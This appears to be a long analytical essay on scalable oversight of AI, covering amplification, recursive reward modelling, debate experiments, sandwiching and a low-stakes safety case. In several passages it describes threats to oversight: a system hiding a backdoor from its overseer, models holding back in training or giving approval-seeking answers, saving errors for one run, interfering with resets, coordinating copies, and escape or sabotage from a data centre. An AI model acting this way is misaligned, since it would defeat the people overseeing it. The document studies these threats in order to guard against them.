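Christiano's condition is closer to the expert formula, which makes it very demanding. If the minister knows any fact that the overseer lacks, the overseer cannot dominate from her standpoint. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that this fact might be a random number she has just thought up. The guru formula avoids this difficulty, and amplification makes the formula practical because the minister can put her private information into the question. This works only for information she can state, and it is harder to state the feel she has developed over thirty years for how her ministry's statistics go wrong.

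Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a trusted forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, you would decide she had gone mad. You should also have some doubt about your ability to pick good advisers. Unlike Christiano's equality, a presumption can accommodate both points, because it gives way to a good enough reason for doubt, such as a sufficiently absurd verdict.

It also fails for an overseer with reasonable doubts about itself. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that fits the minister well. She thinks the report has a 50 per cent chance of being right. She knows that the overseer will put that chance at 90 per cent if the report is right and at 20 per cent if it is wrong. The overseer is plainly worth listening to, but matching its figure would be a mistake, because when she hears "90 per cent" she can be certain that the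 report is right.

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to somebody means preferring to let them decide for you, as with a power of attorney. On an even bet about the report, the minister would break even on average, while the overseer would pick the winning side every time. They prove that having this preference for every possible decision is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which in the present notation is

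E[X | E₁[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and threshold t. On learning that the overseer's estimate is at least t, the minister should have an estimate of at least t herself. Loosening the rule further is risky. A popular alternative, New Reflection, tells her to adopt the opinion the overseer would have after learning exactly what the expert opinion is. As Dorst and colleagues show, that rule accepts an adviser who gives a true hypothesis 20 per cent and a false one 80, and anyone who let such an adviser bet for them would lose every time.

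Total Trust suits a presumption better than Christiano's equality does, because a presumption is a rule about what to act on. Dorst and colleagues also discuss local deference, which means deferring to someone on some questions but not others. For example, you can trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather without asking her whether to throw out old food. The minister only needs to trust the overseer about quantitative easing, so a presumption limited to one kind of question requires much less than universality.

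In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. This principle of epistemic deference rests only on accuracy, and the tax receipts show why greater accuracy does not amount to dominance. The principle also assumes that people can find out the superintelligence's opinion, but an AI trained to win approval may give an answer that differs from its opinion. Christiano has the minister defer to the overseer instead, so nobody has to accept the supervised system's claims on trust.

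### Trust from whose standpoint?

Dominance is relative to E, so a badly informed minister might trust an overseer that a better-informed one would reject. Christiano accepts this, writing that a debate judged by Alice cannot be universal from his standpoint unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. He thinks that, as with any product, engineers at Google might reasonably conclude that their AI serves its users well, and users with different beliefs might disagree.

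Christiano also argues that subjective trust in the overseer is enough. Suppose the supervised system proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the overseer dominates the system from our standpoint, we expect it to know about any backdoor that would work, so we do not expect the trick to succeed, though we do not know that it will fail. But people worry about AI because they have an argument that something bad will happen, and Christiano thinks a technique that answers the argument has dealt with the worry. When a commenter pressed him, he conceded that a system could still get "epistemically lucky" by acting on an assumption that the overseer thinks is silly but that turns out to be true.

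This is a good answer for somebody deciding, from what they know, whether to run a system, but it is a weaker reason for anyone else to presume the verdict correct. Suppose the official and the minister both find a bad statistical argument convincing, and nothing they could learn about the overseer's and the system's beliefs would change their minds. Under the definition, they can then trust an overseer that accepts the argument. Christiano would prefer a definition based on justified belief that doesn't refer to a standpoint, but sees no immediate way to get one.

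Training makes the problem harder. Christiano notes that someone who searches through enough computations may find one that tricks the overseer, so he requires the overseer to dominate the whole search as well. Because training on rewards is such a search, an overseer who understands the finished system but not the process that selected it would not meet this requirement.

### Building up help level by level

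Leike and colleagues propose building a capable overseer in stages, starting with an assistant whose work people can judge unaided. If the first assistant is trustworthy, and each later one is trustworthy whenever the one before it was, then by induction all of them are. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager only has to assess the people who report to her, although nobody could assess the whole firm's work alone.

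Leike and colleagues also borrow the notation of the debate theorem. An official checking a proposal by herself corresponds to ∃x φ(x), which means that the system finds a proposal x and she confirms that it passes her test φ. Adding an assistant that responds with y gives ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), and each further level adds another quantifier. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, and Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that evaluating is easier than doing. The support is indirect, because that belief concerns problems with an exact test for a correct solution, and the official has no such test for the report.

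The step from one level to the next can fail if errors accumulate. Suppose every answer above the lowest level depends on five subanswers, and one wrong subanswer is enough to make it wrong. Whoever writes an answer also makes a new mistake 2 per cent of the time, independently of other mistakes. The table gives the share of wrong answers at each level, first without checks and then with a checker who corrects some errors before the next level uses the answers.

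| Level | No checks | Checker catches 70% of errors | Checker catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single page | 2% | 0.6% | 0.20% |
| One level up | 11% | 1.5% | 0.30% |
| Two levels up | 47% | 2.7% | 0.34% |
| Three levels up | 96% | 4.4% | 0.37% |
| Many levels up | nearly 100% | about 21% | about 0.39% |

Each answer has five chances to pick up an error, so a checker has to stop roughly four errors in five to keep the error rate from rising. If the checker stops 90 per cent of errors, the rate levels off almost at once, and extra levels reduce accuracy very little. With a checker that stops only 70 per cent, the rate rises until about a fifth of the answers are wrong.

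The example understates the method's reliability in one respect, because a good answer often survives a mistake in one of its parts. But it also treats errors as independent, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. Leike and colleagues mention that all the assistants might be copies of one model. If that model misreads a certain kind of table, the checker will probably misread it too and catch far fewer than 90 per cent of those errors. They suggest using several different assistants together and training some of them to look for mistakes. To cover aspects of the work that nobody thought to assess, they propose having one assistant list the things to check and another point out what is missing from the list.

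### Experiments with summaries and critics

In the largest early trial, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A fixed program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised the chunks, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary was left. People rated each summary only against the text it was made from, so they never had to read the book. The researchers estimated that having people rate summaries of whole books directly would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

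Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries earned 6 out of 7 and more than 15 per cent earned 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too, but on average the model did much worse than people. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any of the separate steps, which they attributed to errors accumulating from level to level. The procedure had nothing like a checker who catches 90 per cent of errors. Training on every level did not help, and the last model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before.

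Later experiments tested a single level of help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in summaries of short texts, either alone or with eight criticisms written by a model. Some of the summaries came from people who had planted a subtle flaw. Unaided readers found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time, and readers with the model's criticisms 45 per cent of the time. The assisted readers did not simply accept everything they were shown, since the people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71 per cent of their criticisms valid, against 73 per cent for unaided readers. This is clear evidence that the help works, though assisted readers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

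The same paper contains the most direct test of Christiano's idea. Saunders and colleagues trained each model to judge whether a summary had a flaw and to describe the flaw in words. They then compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries, one using the model's own yes-or-no judgements and the other using people's ratings of the criticisms it wrote. The yes-or-no judgements led to better choices. They found no clear sign that the gap was smaller for larger models, and concluded that a model may know relevant things that it leaves out of its criticisms. An official who relies on written criticisms would then know less than the model, which universality rules out.

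At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the approach to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a critic, CriticGPT, on ratings of how well its criticisms exposed them. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a person's 63 per cent of the time.

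McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who could see the criticism agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no criticism lowered the rating that much for only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first covers only answers that the critic had picked out. Even so, the critic found hundreds of mistaken verdicts in data meant for training.

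The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Criticisms with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms. People working with the critic raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone but more than people alone. These false alarms matter as much to a presumption of correctness as the bugs the critic caught, because an official who trusts her helpers can reject a sound report because of an invented flaw. McAleese and colleagues call their work only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They did not test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings writes better code, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases while removing old ones.

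Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, added more levels of criticism. They suggest that criticising a criticism may be easier than criticising the original answer, and that each further level may be easier still. They recruited 32 graduates and gave them sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, participants were right 66 per cent of the time when answering alone, 83 per cent when judging two answers from other people, 91 per cent when judging two criticisms from other people and 94 per cent one level further up.

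Part of that gain comes from the extra work, because each level draws on everything below it. A vote among seven people who answered separately, which takes about as much effort as the top level, reached 86 per cent. A vote among people who had judged two criticisms reached 91 per cent with similar effort. The structure therefore added something, but much less than the full rise from 66 to 94.

They then had people judge the work of two versions of the AI model Qwen2.5 on questions that most participants found too hard.

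| Task and model | Model alone | Person alone | Judging two answers | Judging two criticisms | One level further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 46% | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63% | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 52% | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |

With help, people beat both their own unaided scores and the model's, which is what amplification is meant to achieve. The last level lowered accuracy in all three rows. With 64 questions, those drops amount to only one to three questions each, so they may be due to chance, but they are no evidence that the improvement continues. Wen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could oversee AI output through this kind of self-criticism, and report notable limitations at the higher levels.

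All these models are far weaker than today's, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The results are evidence that assistance helps at one or two levels, on short tasks with known answers or planted flaws. No experiment used many levels on a task where the people at the top had no other way to check whether they were right.

### Problems that do not come apart

John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky object that many hard problems cannot be split into parts for people to solve separately. Understanding a difficult subject may require one person to hold much of it in mind at once, and people who each see only a fragment may never understand it, however many of them there are. If so, HCH would fail on such problems, and so would a perfect imitation of it.

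In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model summarising the book saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Other losses from splitting a book into passages are harder to repair. Wu and colleagues point out that a novel may build up love or resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to appear in its chapter's summary. They write that splitting tasks "could be fundamentally limiting". They also cite Ought, a research organisation that tested splitting problems among people, for the point that nobody yet knows how many natural tasks can be divided.

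The ministry's report could have the same kind of flaw. Suppose its writer made forty small choices about dates, samples and definitions. Each is defensible on its own, but nearly all of them favour the conclusion. A helper who checks one page at a time would pass every page.

One answer is that the official can split the question more cleverly than a program that cuts a text into chunks. She could ask which way each choice pushes the estimate, then count how many push it each way. Wu and colleagues agree that learning how to divide a task might solve some of their difficulties, but doubt it would solve them all. Somebody would also have to suspect the pattern before looking for it.

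Another is to split the work less finely. Wu and colleagues had to cut books up partly because GPT-3 could read so little at once, and current models can read a whole novel or a hundred-page report in one go. A helper could report that the forty choices lean one way, and the official could verify this by going through them. If the helper reports something less definite, such as an overall impression that the analysis is slanted, she has to take it on trust, which splitting the work was meant to avoid.

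Recursive reward modelling has some advantage here because it divides only the evaluation, so nobody has to write the report in pieces. People can also evaluate work they couldn't produce, as when a reader who can't write a novel notices that one drags. But Leike and colleagues require the parts of the evaluation to cover everything that matters, and it is easy to leave out a check for a slant spread over forty choices.

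Christiano himself goes further, arguing that the overseer does not have to reproduce a system's reasoning in small steps if it can learn from the system's track record that the reasoning works. If a system predicts well by making deductions from a few rules, the overseer can follow the same deductions on past cases, see that they predicted the outcomes, and conclude that the rules are probably true. Christiano then considers a stranger system, which forecasts the stock market by solving for a large table of numbers whose rows stand for unlabelled facts. The overseer can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but to know what the system knows, it would also have to work out what the rows mean by searching for an interpretation that explains the forecasts' success. He is tentatively hopeful that this is possible, and says that opaque computations which "just work" worry him more than systems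 that design other systems. Obfuscated arguments, which are a problem for debate, are also a problem for amplification.

The official can at least test her method before she relies on its verdict. She could ask a colleague to write a second report with a slant spread thinly over many pages, much as Saunders and colleagues had people plant flaws in summaries, and see whether she and her helpers notice it. If they miss it, she has an undercutting defeater for their approval of the real report, at least for slants of that kind.

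## The case for a presumption earned by measured accuracy

The planted report would test the official's method once, against one kind of slant. Anyone who distrusts arguments based on a method's design can ask for a much longer record. On this view, a verdict deserves trust only as far as the same method, with the same kind of judge and question, has given correct verdicts when someone could score them. A proof that honest play wins is then a reason to try a method, but not to believe its results. Doctors already rely on blood tests because they know the error rates, though many couldn't explain the chemistry.

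### Sandwiching

Such a record is hard to build for methods meant to supervise work that the judge cannot check. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this, called sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out in full. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use an oversight method to get good work out of the model, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts score the result only after the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded. If the score is poor, the researchers improve the method and try again. They want a method that works first time on many kinds of task, so that they no longer need the experts.

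The ministry could run its own version. Officials with no training in statistics would use AI help to judge reports on questions that academic economists understand well, and the economists would then mark their verdicts. If the officials did nearly as well as the economists, the ministry would have some reason to let its best economists use the same method on reports they could not judge unaided. Julian Michael makes the same inference in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, where he argues that a protocol that lifts non-experts to expert level is evidence that experts using it could reach reliable superhuman performance. This is an extrapolation, because nobody has scored the experts' verdicts on questions beyond their own ability.

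Bowman and colleagues tested the design with the simplest method available, a chat with an unreliable AI assistant. Some participants answered specialised exam questions. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial was small, with 100 questions per task, and used answer keys in place of experts. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task, who had done better without help than the model did. This was reasonable because the study was meant to test non-experts, but the results therefore apply only to judges who do no better than the model on their own.

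### From error rates to trust in one verdict

Suppose an audit finds that a judge accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 33 per cent of wrong ones. The official with an accepted report needs to know what share of accepted answers are right, which also depends on what share of all the answers judged were right.

| Out of 1,000 answers | 74% are right | 30% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 703 | 285 |
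| Wrong answers accepted | 86 | 231 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 89% | 55% |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 82% | 97% |

The same rule gives both columns:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds before judging × (95 ÷ 33)

An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 2.9. When the system is usually right, an accepted answer is fairly safe to use. When the system is right only 30 per cent of the time, an accepted answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, even though the judge is just as accurate. For 95 per cent of accepted answers to be right in that case, the judge would have to accept only about 2 per cent of wrong answers.

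An official is likely to call for a debate on her hardest questions, which are also the ones the system most often gets wrong. A record from ordinary questions would then make acceptances look more reliable than they are, even if hard questions did not also fool the judge more often. Rejections, by contrast, are more reliable on hard questions. In the right-hand column they are correct 97 per cent of the time, so the ministry could sensibly presume rejections correct without presuming the same of acceptances.

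### Whether honesty pays

A high accuracy score can also reflect the honesty of the AI being judged rather than the quality of the method. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90 per cent of the time. The OpenTrust judge would therefore have been over 90 per cent accurate, but would also have believed any lie from a dishonest model.

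Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different measure, the agent score difference, which captures how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. They run the method twice on each question, instructing the AI to defend the right answer once and the wrong answer once:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after hearing the AI defend it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing the AI defend that answer. The two need not sum to 1, since they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and the AI has no incentive to be honest.

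A small trial with 100 maths problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge used a version of the score that equals twice the gap between the two probabilities, so its maximum is 2. Debate scored about 1.4, a judge with no help 1.2 and consultancy about 0.3. The judge believed a consultant with a wrong answer almost as readily as one with the right answer.

This is the more useful measure for someone designing training, who needs to know whether a model would gain by lying. It is less useful to the official because it leaves out how often the system is right to begin with. It also depends on current models being able to imitate a dishonest model convincingly when a researcher asks them to.

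### Five pairs of models

The 95 and 33 per cent in the example come from a real judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had language models judge the work of stronger models on tasks with known answers. They used 976 programming problems, which hidden tests can check, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and use it to produce another grid exactly.

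In this version of debate, one copy of the stronger model proposes an answer and defends it. Another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and argues for its position. The judge sees the problem and the whole answer, and rules the answer right or wrong. Consultancy is the same without the critic. Neither protocol requires a model to defend an answer it has assessed as wrong, which makes this consultancy harder for debate to beat than the kind that assigns the consultant a wrong answer half of the time.

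When Qwen3.5-35B judged debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, 719 of the 976 proposed programs were right and 257 were wrong. The judge accepted 686 of the right ones and 85 of the wrong ones, so 89 per cent of its 771 acceptances were correct.

Elasky and colleagues report results in macro-F1, which combines a judge's performance on right and wrong answers. For each of the two classes,

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts in the class ÷ (2 × correct verdicts in the class + all errors)

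This judge made 118 errors in all. Its macro-F1 is 0.83, the unweighted average of its F1 for right answers (0.92) and for wrong ones (0.74). A judge that accepted every program would have been right 74 per cent of the time but had a macro-F1 of only 0.42, because it would have caught no wrong answers.

The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy, in percentage points. The other columns are calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues published. Where there are two figures, the first is for consultancy and the second is for debate.

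| Debater and judge | Task | Gain | Answers right before judging | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 74% | 61%, 33% | 81%, 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 63% | 49%, 22% | 77%, 88% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 61% | 70%, 47% | 68%, 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 68% | 42%, 42% | 82%, 83% |
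| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 65% | 38%, 43% | 80%, 79% |

(The consultancy figures assume the same share of right answers as in the debates, which is only roughly true for the Gemini pair and the smaller Qwen pair.)

Debate helped three pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. Where it helped, it did so mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers than under consultancy. They rejected right answers about as rarely under both. If verdicts serve as rewards, accepting wrong answers is the better error to reduce, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to produce more like it.

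Part of the gain for the larger Qwen pair came from a badly instructed baseline. The judge's original instructions told it to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace the program independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these warnings, the judge's macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, and debate's advantage shrank to 7.3 points. With Qwen3.5-122B itself as the judge and the simpler instructions, the advantage was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. These results matter a good deal for comparing the two methods, but less for deciding whether to trust a debate, because macro-F1 under debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four set-ups.

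Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. For the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. The official might get the same benefit from a single independent review of the report. Elasky and colleagues tested only finished models, so rebuttals could still be useful in training.

### An audit before relying on debate

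Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability cannot explain why debate helped only some pairs of critic and judge.

One programming task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program treated any total of at least n as possible, but the minimum is 2n − 1. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

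On another problem, the judge gpt-oss-20B received equally good help but did not use it. The critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge made a table of checks that listed a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99 per cent.

Elasky and colleagues measured how common this was by having another model, Claude Opus, read samples of the correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking. The judges that benefited from debate had nearly always checked. gpt-oss-20B checked in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. It seems to have relied on the critic's speech instead of examining the program.

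*When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends an audit before anyone uses debate on a new kind of question. The auditor takes a small sample of such questions with known answers and measures whether the critic classifies proposed answers better than the unaided judge. The auditor then reads some debates to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only summarises them. If either check fails, more rounds of argument are unlikely to help.

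The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. There are only five pairs, and each met both conditions or neither. The three most capable pairs met both, so greater general ability might explain the whole pattern. No person has checked Claude's reading of the transcripts. The audit also predicts whether debate will improve on consultancy, which is not quite what the official needs to know.

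### Beating a baseline and being reliable

Nearly a quarter of the judge's acceptances were wrong for the Opus pair, which gained the most from debate, compared with about a sixth for the gpt-oss pair, which gained nothing. These error rates can't be used to rank the models, because the two pairs worked on different tasks and the Opus figure rests on only 93 acceptances. But the Opus result does show that a method can produce a large, statistically solid gain and still make too many errors for anyone to rely on it.

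Beth Barnes, who first described the problem of obfuscated arguments, made this point in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained human judges who engage deeply, and a standard such as "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability". Testing whether a method beats a baseline by a significant margin takes many examples, so each has to be quick and shallow. Irving agreed and said this high standard had set Barnes's own experiments apart from some of the later ones. He also thought many later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

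The arithmetic supports Barnes. It takes about 900 questions per method to reliably tell one that is right 85 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent of the time. It takes only 59 to show with 95 per cent confidence that a method is right at least 95 per cent of the time, provided it gets all of them right. With so few questions, each judge could spend days on one. But the number rises quickly with the standard, and showing 99.9 per cent reliability would take about 3,000 questions without a mistake.

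None of the judges in the Elasky experiments comes close to passing such a test. Their results support treating a verdict as evidence, sometimes strong evidence. Whether 89 per cent accuracy is enough for a presumption depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

An average can also hide a cluster of failures on one kind of question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at a method's worst results as well as its average, since a single piece of vulnerable code could let a powerful AI escape control.

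### Questions with no answer key

The main objection to this approach is that the questions that matter most have no known answers to score verdicts against. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because they could check the answers, and they concede that they can't do so in the domains they care about most. A good record on programming problems may not carry over to economics.

Even an existing answer key can be wrong. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the same team found that debate seemed to make judges accept 90 per cent of wrong programs, against 30 per cent when they saw only the answer. They traced this to faulty tasks and tests. One task required a list of dates including both end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test passed only programs that gave nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge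 was marked wrong for accepting them. An automated review flagged problems in 57 per cent of the tasks. If programming tests can be this unreliable, an answer key for economics would need even more care.

Bowman and colleagues answer the objection by proposing sandwiching experiments on many different tasks with increasingly capable models. If a method kept working as the tasks and models changed, it would be more reasonable to expect it to work in the next case than it is after one success. The ministry could add reports on questions that have since been settled, provided the AI had not learned the outcomes in training. Such induction from past cases is weakest where a new system can do something that no earlier system could.

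How far a judge's record applies to new questions also depends on how the judge reached its verdicts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most experiments record whether a judge rejected a flawed answer, but not whether it found the actual flaw. A judge who rejects answers for bad reasons may do well on one set of questions and fail on the next. The paper's five datasets, which range from medicine to the constructed language Lojban, include experts' notes on what is wrong with each flawed solution, so researchers can score the judge's reasons too. The Elasky experiments suggest that scoring reasons is worthwhile. Depending on the format, the reviewing model classed between 30 and 75 per cent of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, meaning that the judge had not done the work to justify them.

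Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, show that some error rates can be worked out without an answer key. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. A person can test the result with a random list of zeros and ones, which takes much less work than redoing the multiplication. Whatever the AI does, a wrong result passes the test at most half of the time, so it has at most about a 3 per cent chance of passing five such tests, each with a new random list. Zhang and colleagues extend this reasoning to people who make mistakes while checking, as long as there is a known limit on how often they do.

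Their guarantee covers each claim separately, so it avoids the problem of averages hiding systematic failures. But it requires a claim that is definitely true or false and a check with a known chance of exposing a false one. The official could use it to confirm that the report's tables match the published data, by comparing randomly chosen entries. For the claim that bond purchases cut unemployment, nobody knows of a check whose chance of exposing an error could be calculated in advance.

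## The case for a presumption only where errors are cheap

A ministry can tolerate that uncertainty in many of its decisions. If an AI system sorts ten thousand invoices by type of spending and gets fifty wrong, the accounts are slightly off until somebody corrects them. An official could presume each answer right while knowing that some are wrong, because no single mistake does much harm. How far to trust a verdict would then depend on both how often verdicts are wrong and how much harm a wrong one does.

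Buhl and colleagues give the most detailed version of this position. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They argue that training through debate could limit the share of a system's outputs that are bad. Such a limit is enough in settings where serious harm requires many bad outputs.

### An AI researcher in a sealed data centre

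In their scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre on questions that would take a person one to three weeks, such as how a program should store results it will need again. After perhaps 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

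The company uses debate to judge each answer and each step of the work, and regularly retrains the system on the verdicts. The finished paper has to pass a stricter test, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times. Developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

Suppose a false paper has a 10 per cent chance of passing each debate. If the debates are independent, only one false paper in a thousand passes three. A sound paper with a 90 per cent chance each time passes all three 73 per cent of the time, so developers who require three passes have to run extra debates and lose about a quarter of the sound papers. But repetition only protects against chance errors, so a false paper that passes because of a fixed flaw in the judge will pass the third debate as easily as the first.

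### The four claims

The developer must defend four claims, in which ε′ and ε stand for error rates.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best play | A proof that such debaters can exist with realistic computing power, signs that more training adds little, and assurance that the models are not holding back | Nobody knows how to get that assurance |
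| Debaters who play that well are wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof that debate reproduces the full computation, and evidence that the full computation is usually right | Human judges' systematic errors, and whether answers are stable |
| In use, the error rate does not rise above a somewhat higher ceiling, ε | Checks that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy | Few, as long as mistakes are cheap |
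| Errors at the rate ε cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome | An estimate of how many bad actions serious harm takes, and of the chance of that many | The sketch covers only one of three kinds of harm |

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare judges' rulings with known answers, although the results might not carry over to other subjects. There, they could only check whether rulings look reasonable and avoid known biases. They also need evidence that the model used in place of human judges imitates them accurately. Nobody yet knows how small the systematic errors would have to be.

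The sketch contains no evidence that answers are stable, meaning that small errors in the parts would leave the final answer unchanged. But under its intended protocol, the system gives no answer to an unstable question, so widespread instability would make the system less useful without making it less safe.

The fourth claim covers three ways to do harm: producing false research, smuggling out malicious code and escaping from the data centre. The sketch develops only the first. It assumes that every error does as much damage as possible, because nobody can tell in advance where the judge will fail.

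Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and one in a thousand is bad, so an average run contains one bad action. If sabotaging a paper takes five bad actions and errors are independent, a run has about a 1 in 270 chance of containing enough of them. If sabotage takes only one bad action, the chance is 63 per cent. Without the resets, bad actions could accumulate across runs, and the chance of at least five in ten runs would be 97 per cent.

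Assuming that errors are independent is generous when a system might be trying to do harm, since it could save its errors for a single run. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might also interfere with the resets, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are so alike.

### What "low stakes" means

The definition comes from Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a long period and very little about any small number of its decisions. In particular, the system must be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources before retraining changes its behaviour. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within

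O(ρk√T)

- ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can cost, if the system behaves well afterwards.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Data from one decision can improve the system only k decisions later.
- T is the total number of decisions.
- O(…) means "at most some fixed multiple of".

The square root reflects learning. The system may handle unfamiliar cases badly at first, but retraining on them improves it. For example, if the chance of a mistake at the t-th decision were 1/√t, a million decisions would produce only about 2,000 mistakes.

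Suppose the ministry uses a system to rule on staff expense claims. A wrong ruling costs at most £100, so ρ = £100, and retraining lags by ten decisions, so k = 10. In the table, the fixed multiple is 1.

| Decisions (T) | Loss if every ruling is wrong (ρT) | Loss while learning (ρk√T) | Learning loss per decision | Loss from a judge who is wrong 1% of the time (ρε′T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £1 million | £100,000 | £10 | £10,000 |
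| 1 million | £100 million | £1 million | £1 | £1 million |
| 100 million | £10 billion | £10 million | 10p | £100 million |

The first formula assumes a perfect training objective, meaning that the verdicts used for retraining are always right. For debaters who are wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases even after good training, Buhl and colleagues give a fuller bound:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Retraining on the verdicts cannot reduce it, because they contain the same errors. In the example, it equals the learning loss after a million decisions and is ten times the learning loss after a hundred million. The ministry can still accept an average loss of about £1 per claim if it saves more than that on staff time.

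The ministry would then presume each ruling correct. Proof that a claim was wrongly paid would cancel the presumption for that claim only.

Now suppose an error in the official's report would lead the government into bond purchases that lose £50 billion. With k still at 10, the system could make ten such decisions before it learned from the first, at a cost of £500 billion. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Even with an average error rate of 1 per cent, a hundred such decisions have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one mistake if errors are independent. Retraining might prevent the next mistake, but it would not recover the money.

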